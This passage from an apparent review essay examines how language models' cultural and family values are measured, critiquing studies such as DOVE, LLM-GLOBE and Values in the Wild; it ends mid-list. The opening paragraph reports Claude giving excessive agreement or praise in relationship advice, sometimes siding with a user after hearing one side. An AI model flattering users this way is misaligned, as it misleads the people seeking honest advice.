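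The models may also have scored high because they sided with the person who asked. The married woman wants to keep her career, the student wants to leave the degree, and the person with anxiety feels a need for help. In each case the family wants the opposite, so a reply that backs the user will look individualist whatever the model's default view of families. Models do sometimes side with users too readily. Anthropic found excessive agreement or praise in 9 percent of Claude's guidance conversations overall but in 25 percent of those about relationships, where Claude sometimes declared the other person wrong after hearing only one side. A fairer test would include reversed dilemmas, such as a woman who wants to stay at home while her husband's family presses her to work. If models also told her to follow her own wishes, their default norm would be that the individual decides, but if they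 urged her to take the job, it would be that careers matter more than households.

### The replies people prefer

Researchers can also find a reference by showing people several replies and asking which they would rather receive. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did this with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Because participants judged actual replies, the study avoids the gap between stated beliefs and advice that weakens comparisons with the World Values Survey. The researchers also released Community Alignment, a separate training dataset of 233,319 comparisons between replies.

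The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts on tasks such as travel recommendations and help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language, with four replies to each. Three replies were curated by hand, one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the ordinary reply of Llama 3.3 70B. The dimension was usually one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. A traditional reply might mention the support of the person's faith, and a secular one might say that healing takes time.

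Choosing a secular-rational or self-expressive reply scored 1, a traditional or survival-oriented reply 0, and a balanced reply 0.5. Averaging a person's scores gave their position on each axis. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

Then 21 models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and a judge based on GPT-4o placed their answers relative to the balanced reply. In English, every model's answers fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' range covers 41 percent of people's preferences, counting everyone who scored at or above the models' lowest score on both axes. The other 59 percent scored lower than every model on at least one axis, meaning they preferred replies that were more traditional or more concerned with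 security.

That figure probably overstates the mismatch somewhat. About 42 of the 60 prompts concerned the two axes, so a participant who saw a third of them made around seven choices per axis, if the prompts divided evenly. An average of seven choices is noisy, so participants' scores would vary even if their tastes were similar, whereas each model's score covers every prompt. The main analysis also leaves out every case in which a participant chose the Llama reply, which removes some of the evidence that people like what models already write. Neither problem explains why all 21 models lean the same way while people's choices centre on the balanced replies.

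The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values, which fits the low Hindi scores in the advice audit. The models could also write traditional replies in English. When the researchers sampled four separate answers to a prompt, only 15 percent of the sets contained at least one traditional answer. When they asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", without saying which values, the share rose to 60 percent. For survival values, it rose from 30 to 53 percent. The default therefore reflects what models produce first, as it did for the film recommendations.

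Calling this default American is misleading because preferences vary widely within each country. Many Americans preferred traditional replies, and many Indians preferred secular ones. In every country studied, the models' answers resemble the preferences of one part of the population.

### Leaving religion out

Advice can also favour a norm by omission. A reply to a grieving person that suggests a friend, a therapist and a walk, but not prayer or a priest, favours a secular norm even if nothing in it is hostile to religion. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, call this omissive bias and built a benchmark to measure it. The researchers are mainly from religiously affiliated universities, including Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva.

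One study used 343 questions on subjects such as forgiveness, marriage, addiction and death, none of which mentions religion. Of these, 205 came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest came mostly from religious and university contributors. In a survey, 1,125 people in the United States said whether they would expect an answer to each question to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The average response was close to "maybe", and religious participants expected such references more often than others did.

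The final benchmark uses 150 of the questions. Each of 27 models answered every question once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers for any reference to religion, however brief. Religion came up in about 8 percent of answers (mean score 0.084). Most models were close to that figure, but Grok 4.20 was noticeably higher.

This number is a poor guide to how often models mention religion in general, because Wingate and colleagues kept the questions on which people's expectations and models' answers differed most. An earlier filter had already selected questions for which a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. The survey may also have raised expectations by introducing the questions as "ethical, moral or religious". Participants even expected a religious element in the answer to "How old is the universe?" The survey asked what people expected, not what they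 wanted, and it described a conversation between two ordinary people, so it is even weaker evidence of what they want from a chatbot.

The judge may have missed some references as well. One of the paper's examples of an answer with no religious content is GPT-5.4's reply to a person who regrets their mistakes. That reply recommends talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor", which arguably should have counted, since the rule covers any mention of a religious leader. In Liu and colleagues' study of implicit values, models also had the most trouble recognising religious values.

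The paper contradicts itself on where the omission is greatest. Its results section gives grief and happiness higher scores than meaning and ethics, but its discussion lists grief and happiness among the lowest. The claim that models treat religion as an abstract subject and ignore it in practical life therefore needs a clearer analysis. The evidence for a general shortage of religious mentions is better. Across all 343 questions, people's expectations and the models' mentions correlated at only 0.257, so models did not reliably mention religion where Americans expected it.

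### Values in real conversations

Test prompts may not resemble what people ask. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied actual use, sampling 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and keeping the 308,210 in which the answers called for judgement. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and labelled each reply with values such as "professionalism" or "historical accuracy". This produced a list of 3,307 values.

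The most common values were about good service: "helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9 percent. Values that appear unusually often in a particular task are more useful for studying cultural defaults. For relationship advice, these were "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". Advice about boundaries assumes that relatives or partners are separate people whose claims on one another have limits. The applicant's parents might not share that view of a family, although a reply could recommend boundaries and still tell the applicant to stay.

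The analysis shows that "healthy boundaries" was more common in relationship advice than in other conversations, but not that it was common overall. Huang and colleagues also point out that short English labels may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives. A coder working in Hindi might have described the same reply in terms of duty or family honour. Jeripity Venkata credits this research with finding that Claude emphasises personal autonomy in about 35 percent of exchanges, but the paper's main results don't include that figure.

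In the same conversations, Claude supported users' expressed values in nearly 45 percent of cases and strongly resisted them in 3 percent. It offered a different perspective in 6.6 percent, most often in discussions of mental health and relationships. Some of the values in its advice therefore come from the user, and a test with fixed dilemmas can't show this.

A successor, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), compares 20 languages using 309,815 conversations with three newer Claude models. It adjusts for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. The researchers merged the values into 339 and looked for the main ways in which replies differed. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more encouragement and humour, and most rigorous in English and Russian, with more challenges to the user's assumptions. They were most deferential in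 Arabic and most cautious in English.

None of the four axes measures individualism versus collectivism. Deference here means accommodating the user, not obeying parents, so a deferential reply to the applicant might well support leaving home. Together the axes account for only 15 percent of the variation in values, and the rest could include a difference in family norms. The study does show that users who make similar requests in different languages get different treatment. The researchers note that a business plan could seem stronger or weaker to its owner depending on whether the owner asked Claude about it in Hindi or in Russian.

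### Should advice follow the local majority?

A gap between advice and national opinion is a fault only if advice ought to match national opinion. One reason to think it should is that people live with the consequences of advice among their own relatives and neighbours. A woman who keeps her job against the wishes of her husband's family may lose their help with children or money, and advice that overlooks this serves her badly even if she shares the values behind it. When *CCD-Bench* (2025) had models choose among options representing different cultures, they favoured the Nordic and Germanic ones. The paper warns that such advice can seem naive or disrespectful where people regard hierarchy as legitimate.

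Supporters of local norms also point out that a few models now advise people in nearly every country, whereas a newspaper columnist with strong views on marriage is one voice among many. Jeripity Venkata fears that a steady push in one direction will make societies more alike. A model can't avoid the issue by keeping to secular, individual terms, because, as Wingate and colleagues argue, secularism isn't necessarily neutral.

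The main objection is that a national average may not describe the person asking. People often seek advice because they disagree with those around them. Taken literally, the audit's Indian anchor of 1.00 for women's careers would require a strongly collectivist reply to a woman who has just said that she wants to keep working. The chatbot would be advising her to give way because of what other people told interviewers. Chatbot users may also differ from the rest of their country, and they may belong to a religious or regional minority whose norms the average hides. Zhang and colleagues found a wide spread within all five countries, which gives this objection empirical support. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that his audit doesn't measure what users in any country want.

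The two sides are partly talking about different uses of local norms. Advice can use a norm to predict what will happen, or treat it as a reason to do as others wish. A good reply to the married woman could explain how her in-laws are likely to react, and how other women have handled the same situation, without advising her to obey her in-laws. The argument from consequences supports only the first use, and the objection about dissenters applies only to the second. A single score for individualism doesn't show how a reply uses local norms, since a reply that ignores the in-laws and one that prepares her for their anger could both get a 4.

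Several researchers propose offering users a choice. *CCD-Bench* recommends presenting several options and openly stating the values behind each, and Wingate and colleagues suggest asking whether the user would like a religious perspective. This would help users whose views the default leaves out, but people who wanted a plain answer would get longer replies. Leaving the decision to the user is not neutral either. Anthropic takes a side here, because the principles it trains Claude on include preserving the user's autonomy. In its study of languages, Anthropic leaves open how far Claude's values should vary between them, and says this depends on the views of the people who speak them.

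Researchers could ask people in each country to rate the same advice twice, once as if they had asked for it and once as if their grown child had. If Indian parents and their adult children disagreed with each other more than Indians and Americans did, a national average would be a poor target for advice to either generation.

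## How does model writing compare with writing by people from a culture?

Advice is hard to compare with survey answers, so some researchers use human texts as the reference instead of survey averages. They compare a model's essay with one that somebody in Korea or Japan wrote on the same topic.

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* that forced-choice questions test what a model knows about values rather than which values it favours. They also argue that national averages hide differences between groups within a country.

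Questionnaires are an imperfect measure of values even for people. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in value questionnaires and state their priorities in specific situations, including family ones. The questionnaires only weakly predicted those priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. The study also found that people with different priorities can give similar answers, which makes it harder to infer values from an essay.

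### From blog posts to value codes

For their method, DOVE, Lee and colleagues gathered blog posts, essays, petitions and answers from question-and-answer sites, and used a language model to pick out those that express personal views. The model also gave each text a topic in English, such as "the role of money in people's lives". The researchers merged near-identical topics and kept 824 that had at least one text from each of four countries. The collection has 15,213 texts: 7,277 from the United States, 4,951 from China, 1,662 from Japan and 1,323 from South Korea.

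People wrote these texts without a researcher's prompt, and the topics came afterwards, whereas the models were told to write a piece on the topic. The two tasks differ, but less than a survey and an essay do.

GPT-5.2 then reads each text, sums up the author's final position and lists the values that support it in sentences such as "The author values service to others." Its instructions are to ignore views that the author mentions only to reject. A program groups sentences with similar embeddings, and each group becomes a value code with a short name. Lee and colleagues built the codebook from 9,110 of the human texts and 1,566 texts by three models. It initially had 1,309 codes.

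Many of the codes overlapped, so the researchers refined the codebook in rounds. In each round, a smaller model tried to reconstruct every text from only its topic and codes. The closer the result was to the original, the more the codes had preserved. The program then merged rarely used codes with their nearest neighbours. For example, "altruistic helping" and "selfless service" became "prosocial service". It also split heavily used codes that still gave poor reconstructions, such as "curious openness", which became "intellectual curiosity" and "intellectual openness". Four rounds reduced the codebook to 213 codes.

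In simplified form, the aim is to find the codebook C that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(C) = R − β₁ × H_text + β₂ × H_all

- R is the average reconstruction error, meaning how far the rewritten texts are from the originals.
- H_text is the average entropy of the codes within a single text. It is high when the text's weight is spread over several codes.
- H_all is the entropy of the codes over the whole collection. It is high when the collection as a whole uses a great many codes about equally.
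- β₁ and β₂ set how much the two entropies count. Lee and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.08.

The minus sign rewards a codebook that captures several values in one essay, and the plus sign penalises one that spreads the collection over near-duplicate codes. The paper's main text describes the last term as encouraging the use of every code, but a penalty on entropy discourages that, as the appendix correctly describes.

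The program codes a text by comparing each value sentence with every code, dividing the sentence's weight among the most similar codes and averaging over the sentences. It coded one American blogger's essay on death, which argued that people should believe whatever they like, as 29 percent "personal freedom", 24 percent "embracing uncertainty" and 12 percent "open-mindedness". It also assigned 15 percent to "time autonomy", although none of the essay's four value sentences is about time, so the matching adds some noise.

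Four Korean annotators with a background in psychology checked 50 coded texts and found the codes adequate in 92 percent of their judgements, but they rated only 77 percent of a sample of 100 codes from the codebook as meaningful. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 found all of a text's core values in 80 percent of cases. The human-written texts in these checks were Korean or English, so the coding of Chinese and Japanese writing remains untested.

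### Moving weight between codes

Averaging over all the texts in a set gives a distribution, which is the share of the total weight that each code receives. DOVE compares the human and model distributions by optimal transport, a method that finds the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Leaving out a smoothing term and a final correction, the distance is the smallest possible value of

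(sum of Dᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ) + γ × [KL(r, h) + KL(c, m)]

- πᵢⱼ is the weight moved from code i in the human texts to code j in the model's texts.
- Dᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of weight. It is low when the two codes have similar meanings and when people often express both in the same text.
- h and m are the human and model distributions.
- r and c are the amounts of human and model weight that the rearrangement matches for each code.
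- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that is 0 when the matched weight equals the available weight and grows with the mismatch.
- γ sets the size of that penalty. Lee and colleagues used 0.5.

An invented example with three codes shows how this works. Suppose Korean essays and two models write about what grown children owe their parents:

| | Filial devotion | Family harmony | Individual autonomy |
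|---|---|---|---|
| Korean essays | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Suppose the distance between filial devotion and family harmony is 0.1, and the distance from either of them to individual autonomy is 0.5. Matching model A means moving 0.3 of the essays' weight from filial devotion to family harmony, which gives a total distance of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Matching model B means moving the same weight to individual autonomy, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A code-by-code comparison would put both models equally far from the essays, because each has 0.3 of its weight on a different code from the essays, but optimal transport puts model B five times as far away as model A.

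The transport is called unbalanced because some weight can stay unmatched, with a penalty. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example replaces the KL penalty with a flat penalty of 0.2 per unit on each side, or 0.4 for a unit unmatched on both. For model A, moving the weight still adds less to the distance, at 0.1 per unit, than leaving it unmatched. For model B, leaving the weight unmatched adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, less than the 0.15 for moving it, so the distance falls to 0.12. Allowing unmatched weight limits how much a few very unusual texts can affect the result.

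The measured distances are mostly below 0.1. Lee and colleagues convert each one into a similarity score, (0.1 − distance) × 10, and report it as a percentage, so a distance of 0.04 becomes 60%.

### A good partner, according to a Korean writer and a model

The paper illustrates the method with two texts on the qualities of a good romantic partner. The Korean author tells readers to find a man who keeps improving himself, enjoys pleasure but knows when to stop, worries when they are ill and puts his family's happiness first. The author also tells them to avoid one who is obsessed with drinking with his friends, and to notice what music a man plays in the car. The text by DeepSeek-V3.1 recommends a partner who listens for the feelings behind words and respects the other's autonomy, and it describes a relationship as a collaboration between "two whole individuals". Among the codes found in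 the pair, "family harmony" fits the Korean text, and "personal autonomy" and "mutual emotional validation" fit the model's.

This looks like a contrast between collectivism and individualism, but the texts also differ in genre. The Korean author gives practical warnings about husbands, while the model wrote a general essay. Another pair in the paper shows the opposite contrast. A Chinese author writing about children's use of computers argued that parents should trust their children and let them make mistakes, and the text scored 27 percent for "child autonomy". Llama 4 Maverick's essay recommended rules and monitoring, scored 80 percent for "child digital safety" and had no notable weight on autonomy.

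### Which country's writing do the models resemble?

Lee and colleagues compared 12 fairly small models, three developed in each of the four countries. The prompts named no country, so the scores reflect the models' defaults. All 12 models came closest to the Korean texts, including those developed in the United States. The average scores, calculated from the published results, were 60.9 for South Korea, 58.0 for Japan, 52.7 for China and 52.3 for the United States.

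The ranking of countries seems to depend heavily on how the researchers sampled and measured the texts, which weakens this apparent evidence against an American default. When they used only a fifth of the topics, nine of the 12 models came closest to Chinese writing. With the first, unrefined codebook, all 12 were closest to Japanese writing, and with no codebook, 11 were closest to Chinese. The four collections also differ in size and in the kinds of sites they come from.

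Comparing different models with the same country's texts should be safer, but the scores may still reflect something other than culture. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored highest for all four countries, and the Korean model EXAONE 3.5 scored lowest for Korean writing. Perhaps some models write more like people in general. The paper doesn't report how far one country's texts are from another's, or two halves of the Korean texts from each other, so there is no human baseline for judging a score of 61.

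### How well does DOVE pass its own tests?

Lee and colleagues compared DOVE with five existing methods. One uses the World Values Survey, and GlobalOpinionQA also uses survey questions. CDEval has two-option questions on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. NormAd tests judgements of etiquette, and NaVAB tests agreement with value statements quoted from national sources.

| Method | Change in score after steering | Average correlation with other methods | Average correlation with downstream tasks |
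|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | +0.08% | −9.76% | 16.20% |
| GlobalOpinionQA | −1.56% | −17.95% | −13.05% |
| CDEval | +0.76% | −14.40% | 23.56% |
| NormAd | +4.25% | −1.57% | 0.90% |
| NaVAB | −1.15% | 4.43% | −20.77% |
| DOVE | +5.60% | 6.00% | 31.56% |

The correlations are given as percentages, so 31.56 percent means a correlation of 0.3156. DOVE has the best figure in every column, but each result is weaker than it looks.

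For the steering test, the researchers told gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to reply from the perspective of a Chinese, Japanese, Korean or American person. A good measure should then show the model's writing moving towards that country's. Scores rose by 5.60 percent on average, almost entirely because the Chinese persona raised the score for Chinese writing by 20.25 percent. The Japanese and Korean personas raised the scores for Japanese and Korean writing by about 2 percent each, and the American persona lowered the score for American writing by 2.22 percent. The Chinese persona brought the model closer to Korean writing than the Korean persona did. Either DOVE detects the change reliably only for China, or the model plays the other roles badly.

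The second test is whether methods that are supposed to measure the same thing rank the models alike. DOVE's average correlation with the other methods is 0.06. Lee and colleagues blame the older methods, whose results also conflict with one another. They may be right, but a correlation near zero is no evidence that DOVE measures cultural values.

In the downstream tasks, a model must answer yes or no when asked whether a comment is offensive. Four benchmarks use comments in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English respectively. The fifth, D3CODE, uses English comments that people from all four countries rated. Recognising offensive comments is very different from expressing values in an essay about marriage, and it is an odd test for a method whose developers object to forced-choice questions.

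The figure of 31.56 percent is the average of the correlations for the five benchmarks. Recalculating these from the published scores gives 0.39 for the Chinese benchmark, 0.37 for the Japanese, 0.33 for the Korean, −0.10 for the American and 0.59 for D3CODE. With only 12 models, a correlation has to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the first four are well below that.

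The 0.59 correlation for D3CODE has a different weakness, because it pools the results for all four countries. The models had their highest DOVE scores for Korea and also agreed best with Korean raters, while both figures were low for China. Such differences between countries can produce a high correlation even if DOVE scores don't distinguish better models from worse ones. Within single countries, the D3CODE correlations average about zero. Using the within-country correlations instead would reduce DOVE's overall figure to about 20 percent and the World Values Survey's to about 14 percent, making DOVE's lead much smaller.

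Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, which is called an ablation, and measured the average correlation with the downstream tasks again:

| Version of DOVE | Correlation with downstream tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 31.56% |
| Without the term that reduces redundancy | 21.54% |
| With cosine similarity in place of optimal transport | 13.16% |
| With the first, unrefined codebook | 8.98% |
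| Without a codebook | 5.49% |

Every part appears to help, but the paper prints identical model scores for the version without a codebook and the version without the redundancy term. Identical scores can't produce both 5.49 and 21.54 percent, so at least one of those rows must contain an error. The ablations also share the problems of the downstream tasks, so they show only which version best predicts how well this small group of models detects offensive comments.

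DOVE also relies on another model to extract values from the texts. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5 nano for this step lowered the correlation only slightly, to 28.11 percent, but changed the scores a great deal. The Chinese model GLM-4-9B's score for American writing fell from 48 to 10. A DOVE score can therefore be interpreted only together with the model that extracted the values.

### What people and models learn from the same stories

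Some of these problems disappear when people and models get the same task. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and machine-translated each one into all 14 languages. For each of the 196 texts, three people recruited online in the country matching the text's language wrote the moral of the story, producing 588 morals in total. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same task.

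The people's answers provide a human baseline, which DOVE lacks. Wu and Piper measured how alike two morals are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 when people used different languages, and only about 0.01 higher when they used the same language. The p-value for this difference is 0.054 in the main text and 0.005 in the appendix, so its statistical significance is uncertain. Either way, it is tiny compared with the differences between individuals, and two Czech readers disagreed about a story almost as much as a Czech and a Korean did.

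Differences between cultures may be larger in other kinds of writing. Plot summaries leave out much of a novel's cultural detail, and people who do online surveys may be unusually alike across countries. GPT-4o also corrected the grammar of the morals and cut each one to a single sentence. Embeddings can miss a difference in values between two similarly worded sentences. Still, the result suggests that any comparison with human writing should account for how much the human texts differ from one another. Before concluding that a model's essay is far from Korean values, for example, researchers need to show that it is farther from Korean essays than those essays are from each other.

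The models varied much less than the people did. The morals GPT-4o wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.68, and Gemini's averaged 0.57. For one Dutch detective novel, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of its 14 morals. Human readers of the same summary wrote that even an old hand can make a mistake, or that not knowing is sometimes a remedy. Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) found in *Research Borderlands* that models also made academic texts from different research cultures more alike.

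The story study is somewhat unfair to the models because it compares 14 answers from one model with answers from many different people. One person who wrote all 14 morals would probably repeat themselves too. Wu and Piper also gave the models a different prompt. They told each model to imagine having grown up in the country and to reflect values that are "important and widely accepted in your culture", but asked people only for the story's central lesson. The study therefore tests how models write when told to reflect a culture, and that instruction may have steered them towards uncontroversial morals.

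Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini label morals written by people and by models with Schwartz's ten basic values. By GPT-4o's labels, 36 percent of the human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with 3 percent of the models' morals. By Gemini's labels, the figures were 5 percent and 0.1 percent. By both sets of labels, the models overused common values such as security and benevolence and underused rarer ones such as power and pleasure.

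In a final test, readers from the same 14 language groups chose between pairs of morals for five of the stories. They strongly preferred morals written for the story they had just read. When both morals were written by people for that story, readers slightly preferred the one from their own culture, which again suggests a small cultural difference. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, even when the human moral came from their own culture.

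Yao and colleagues warn that a preference for a reply reflects both agreement with its values and approval of its other qualities, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o understood people's values better than their compatriots did. The morals GPT-4o wrote were polished and general, and on average they were closer to each person's moral than two people's morals were to each other. A statement near the middle of many opinions can please most readers while leaving out what any one of them would have written.

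## Do free-text results agree with the survey scores of the same models?

Comparing a model's essays with human essays shows whose writing they resemble. It doesn't show whether a questionnaire, which is far quicker to run, would have led to the same conclusion about the model. Only researchers who give both tasks to the same models can find that out, and their results bear on three different kinds of agreement:

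- the same direction of lean, such as individualist in both formats;
- the same ranking of models or countries;
- the same answer to the same question.

Free-text and survey results can agree on a model's overall lean, on its individual answers or on how models rank, and none of these guarantees the others. Suppose a questionnaire and a set of advice requests cover the same ten family decisions, and a model favours the individual on seven of them in each format. The overall lean is the same, but if the three exceptions are different decisions in each format, the model has given the same answer on only four of the ten. If a second model favours the individual on eight decisions in the questionnaire and six in its advice, the ranking of the two models reverses between formats, although both still favour the individual overall.

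Neither Bhatt and Diaz's study of stories nor the advice audit tests any of the three, because neither gave the models a questionnaire.

### Early results from political tests and lists

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested whether models take the same positions in multiple choice and free text. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B first chose among four levels of agreement, then wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same propositions. Each format had ten wordings, and GPT-4 labelled the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from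 mostly disagreeing in multiple choice to mostly agreeing in free text on any proposition.

The models' answers shifted only away from agreement in free text, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself made them more likely to agree. Röttger and colleagues report that the free text was more right-leaning and libertarian, but if a model simply agrees less often, the direction of its political shift depends on how the test words its propositions.

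The questionnaire answers were also inconsistent with one another. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. These counts include any proposition with conflicting answers, while the comparison of formats uses majority answers, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Still, sensitivity to wording probably explains some of the disagreement between formats.

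In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) put the same propositions to six open-weight models in survey and free-text formats, collecting 156,240 answers. Many prompts assigned the model an age, gender, class, nationality or political orientation. For each proposition, the researchers measured the gap between formats by adding up the absolute differences in the shares of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers, then halving the total. A score of 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap. The gap was smaller for left-leaning personas in every model, so agreement between the formats depends partly on the assigned persona.

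Wright and colleagues also searched the free text for recurring justifications, or tropes, and found 584. On social questions, 32 of them appeared under far-left, mainstream and far-right personas alike, although political personas had produced very different questionnaire answers. Coding replies for stances could therefore give different results from coding the same replies for values. For example, two replies to the applicant with the job offer could give opposite advice and both appeal to mutual respect. However, the method kept fewer than 4 percent of the sentences, so the overlap covers only part of what the models wrote.

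Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) directly tested the cultural defaults of three OpenAI models in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*. They asked in 11 languages for lists of ten items, such as public holidays, songs, books or mountains, and counted how many items came from the culture of the prompt's language. The models also answered World Values Survey statements in six of the languages. The distances below are averages over the non-English prompts.

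| Model | Own-culture items out of 10, English prompts | Own-culture items out of 10, other prompts | Distance from people who speak the prompt's language | Distance from English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 8.8 | 3.1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | 7.3 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Free-text and survey results lean in the same direction. In Chinese, ChatGPT included Thanksgiving and St Patrick's Day in a list of holidays, and its survey answers were closer to those of English speakers than to those of Chinese people. But the list shows only which cultural setting ChatGPT assumes by default. Its agreement with the values stated in the survey answers doesn't show whether the norms in ChatGPT's advice lean the same way.

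Wang and colleagues conclude that English-speaking culture dominates GPT-4 the most and text-davinci-003 the least. The lists and the distances from English speakers support that ranking, but the distances from the users' own populations do not. GPT-4 came closest to those populations even though its lists had the fewest local items. Two random rankings of only three models would match one time in six.

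### LLM-GLOBE: ratings against short written answers

*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) made a much larger comparison, based on the nine dimensions of the GLOBE study of managers. It tested four US models (Claude, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) in English and four Chinese models (Ernie 3.5, Ernie 4.0, GLM-4 and Qwen-14B) in Chinese, so the results can't separate the effect of the developer's country from the effect of the language.

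For the ratings, the researchers combined 75 GLOBE items with 163 kinds of company and three job levels to make 36,675 prompts. Each prompt assigned the model a position and asked for a number from 1 to 7. For the written answers, each model received 900 prompts, 100 per dimension. The researchers wrote 10 of each 100, and GPT-4 generated the other 90. A typical prompt asked whether bonuses should depend on merit or be equal for everyone in the same role, and requested a short explanation. None of the prompts named a country.

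Four models then scored the written answers from 1 to 7. To combine their scores, Karinshak and colleagues had people rate 216 answers and fitted this equation to 144 of them:

score = 0.619 × GPT-4 + 0.433 × Claude 3 Opus + 0.014 × Qwen-72B − 0.016 × Ernie 4.0 − 0.372 (for answers in Chinese) + a constant

On the 72 remaining answers, the result differed from the human rating by 0.64 points on average. This is a fairly lenient test, because the researchers split the answers at random and the same prompts could appear in both groups. The weights also give the two Chinese jurors almost no influence. The language term lowers the scores of every Chinese answer by 0.372 points on all nine dimensions. This may correct a real tendency of the jurors to score Chinese text too high, but the dimensions probably don't all need the same correction.

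The table shows the average scores, with those of human managers from GLOBE.

| Dimension | US models, ratings | US models, written | US managers | Chinese models, ratings | Chinese models, written | Chinese managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Power distance (accepting hierarchy) | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Institutional collectivism | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
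| In-group collectivism (family and organisation) | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 3.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Uncertainty avoidance (relying on rules) | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Assertiveness | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Future orientation | 2.8 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Humane orientation (rewarding kindness) | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

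The US models' free-text and survey scores fall on opposite sides of the neutral point, 4, on eight of the nine dimensions, all except power distance. The Chinese models' scores do so only on power distance and assertiveness.

The ratings look suspicious because the US models score below 4 on every dimension and the Chinese models score above 4. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the US models oppose hierarchy, equality between men and women, planning ahead and kindness. Karinshak and colleagues suspect that each model favours one part of the scale whatever the question. GLM-4, for instance, averages more than 5 on every dimension.

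The direction of the scale may be another cause. In the item the paper prints, 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree", and agreeing indicates high uncertainty avoidance. The paper nevertheless treats 7 as high, and it describes the numerical answers as needing no further processing. If nobody reversed such items, agreement would count as disagreement. As a rough check, we can subtract every average from 8. The US models' ratings then fall on the same side as their written answers on eight dimensions instead of one, but the Chinese models' ratings do so on only two instead of seven. A reversed scale therefore can't explain all the results, but it could explain most of the disagreement for the US models.

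The eight models can also be ranked on each dimension from the published averages, once by their ratings and once by their written answers. The nine rank correlations average about zero, ranging from −0.79 for humane orientation to 0.88 for institutional collectivism. The correlation of 0.81 for in-group collectivism, the dimension closest to family advice, is probably a coincidence. The ratings put the models in much the same order on most dimensions, with GLM-4 always first, so the two rankings agree wherever the Chinese models happen to score higher in writing.

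The written answers show a plausible difference between the US and Chinese models. One prompt asked whether a professor should give a bonus point to each student who completes a course evaluation, or to everyone if enough students do. All four US models chose the individual reward, and three of the four Chinese models chose the group reward. Across all the prompts, the Chinese models scored significantly higher on both kinds of collectivism.

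### "Break the Checkbox": four levels of constraint

LLM-GLOBE used different questions for its two formats. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) came closer to asking the same questions in both, using the ten items of the Inglehart–Welzel map and Hofstede's 24 questions. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt told the model to imagine being a married, well-educated man of 52 from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, so the study measures how well a model plays a German, Bangladeshi or American man, not what it assumes when the prompt gives no culture.

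There were four versions of each question. For abortion, they were:

- give a number from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable);
- give a number on the same scale in reverse;
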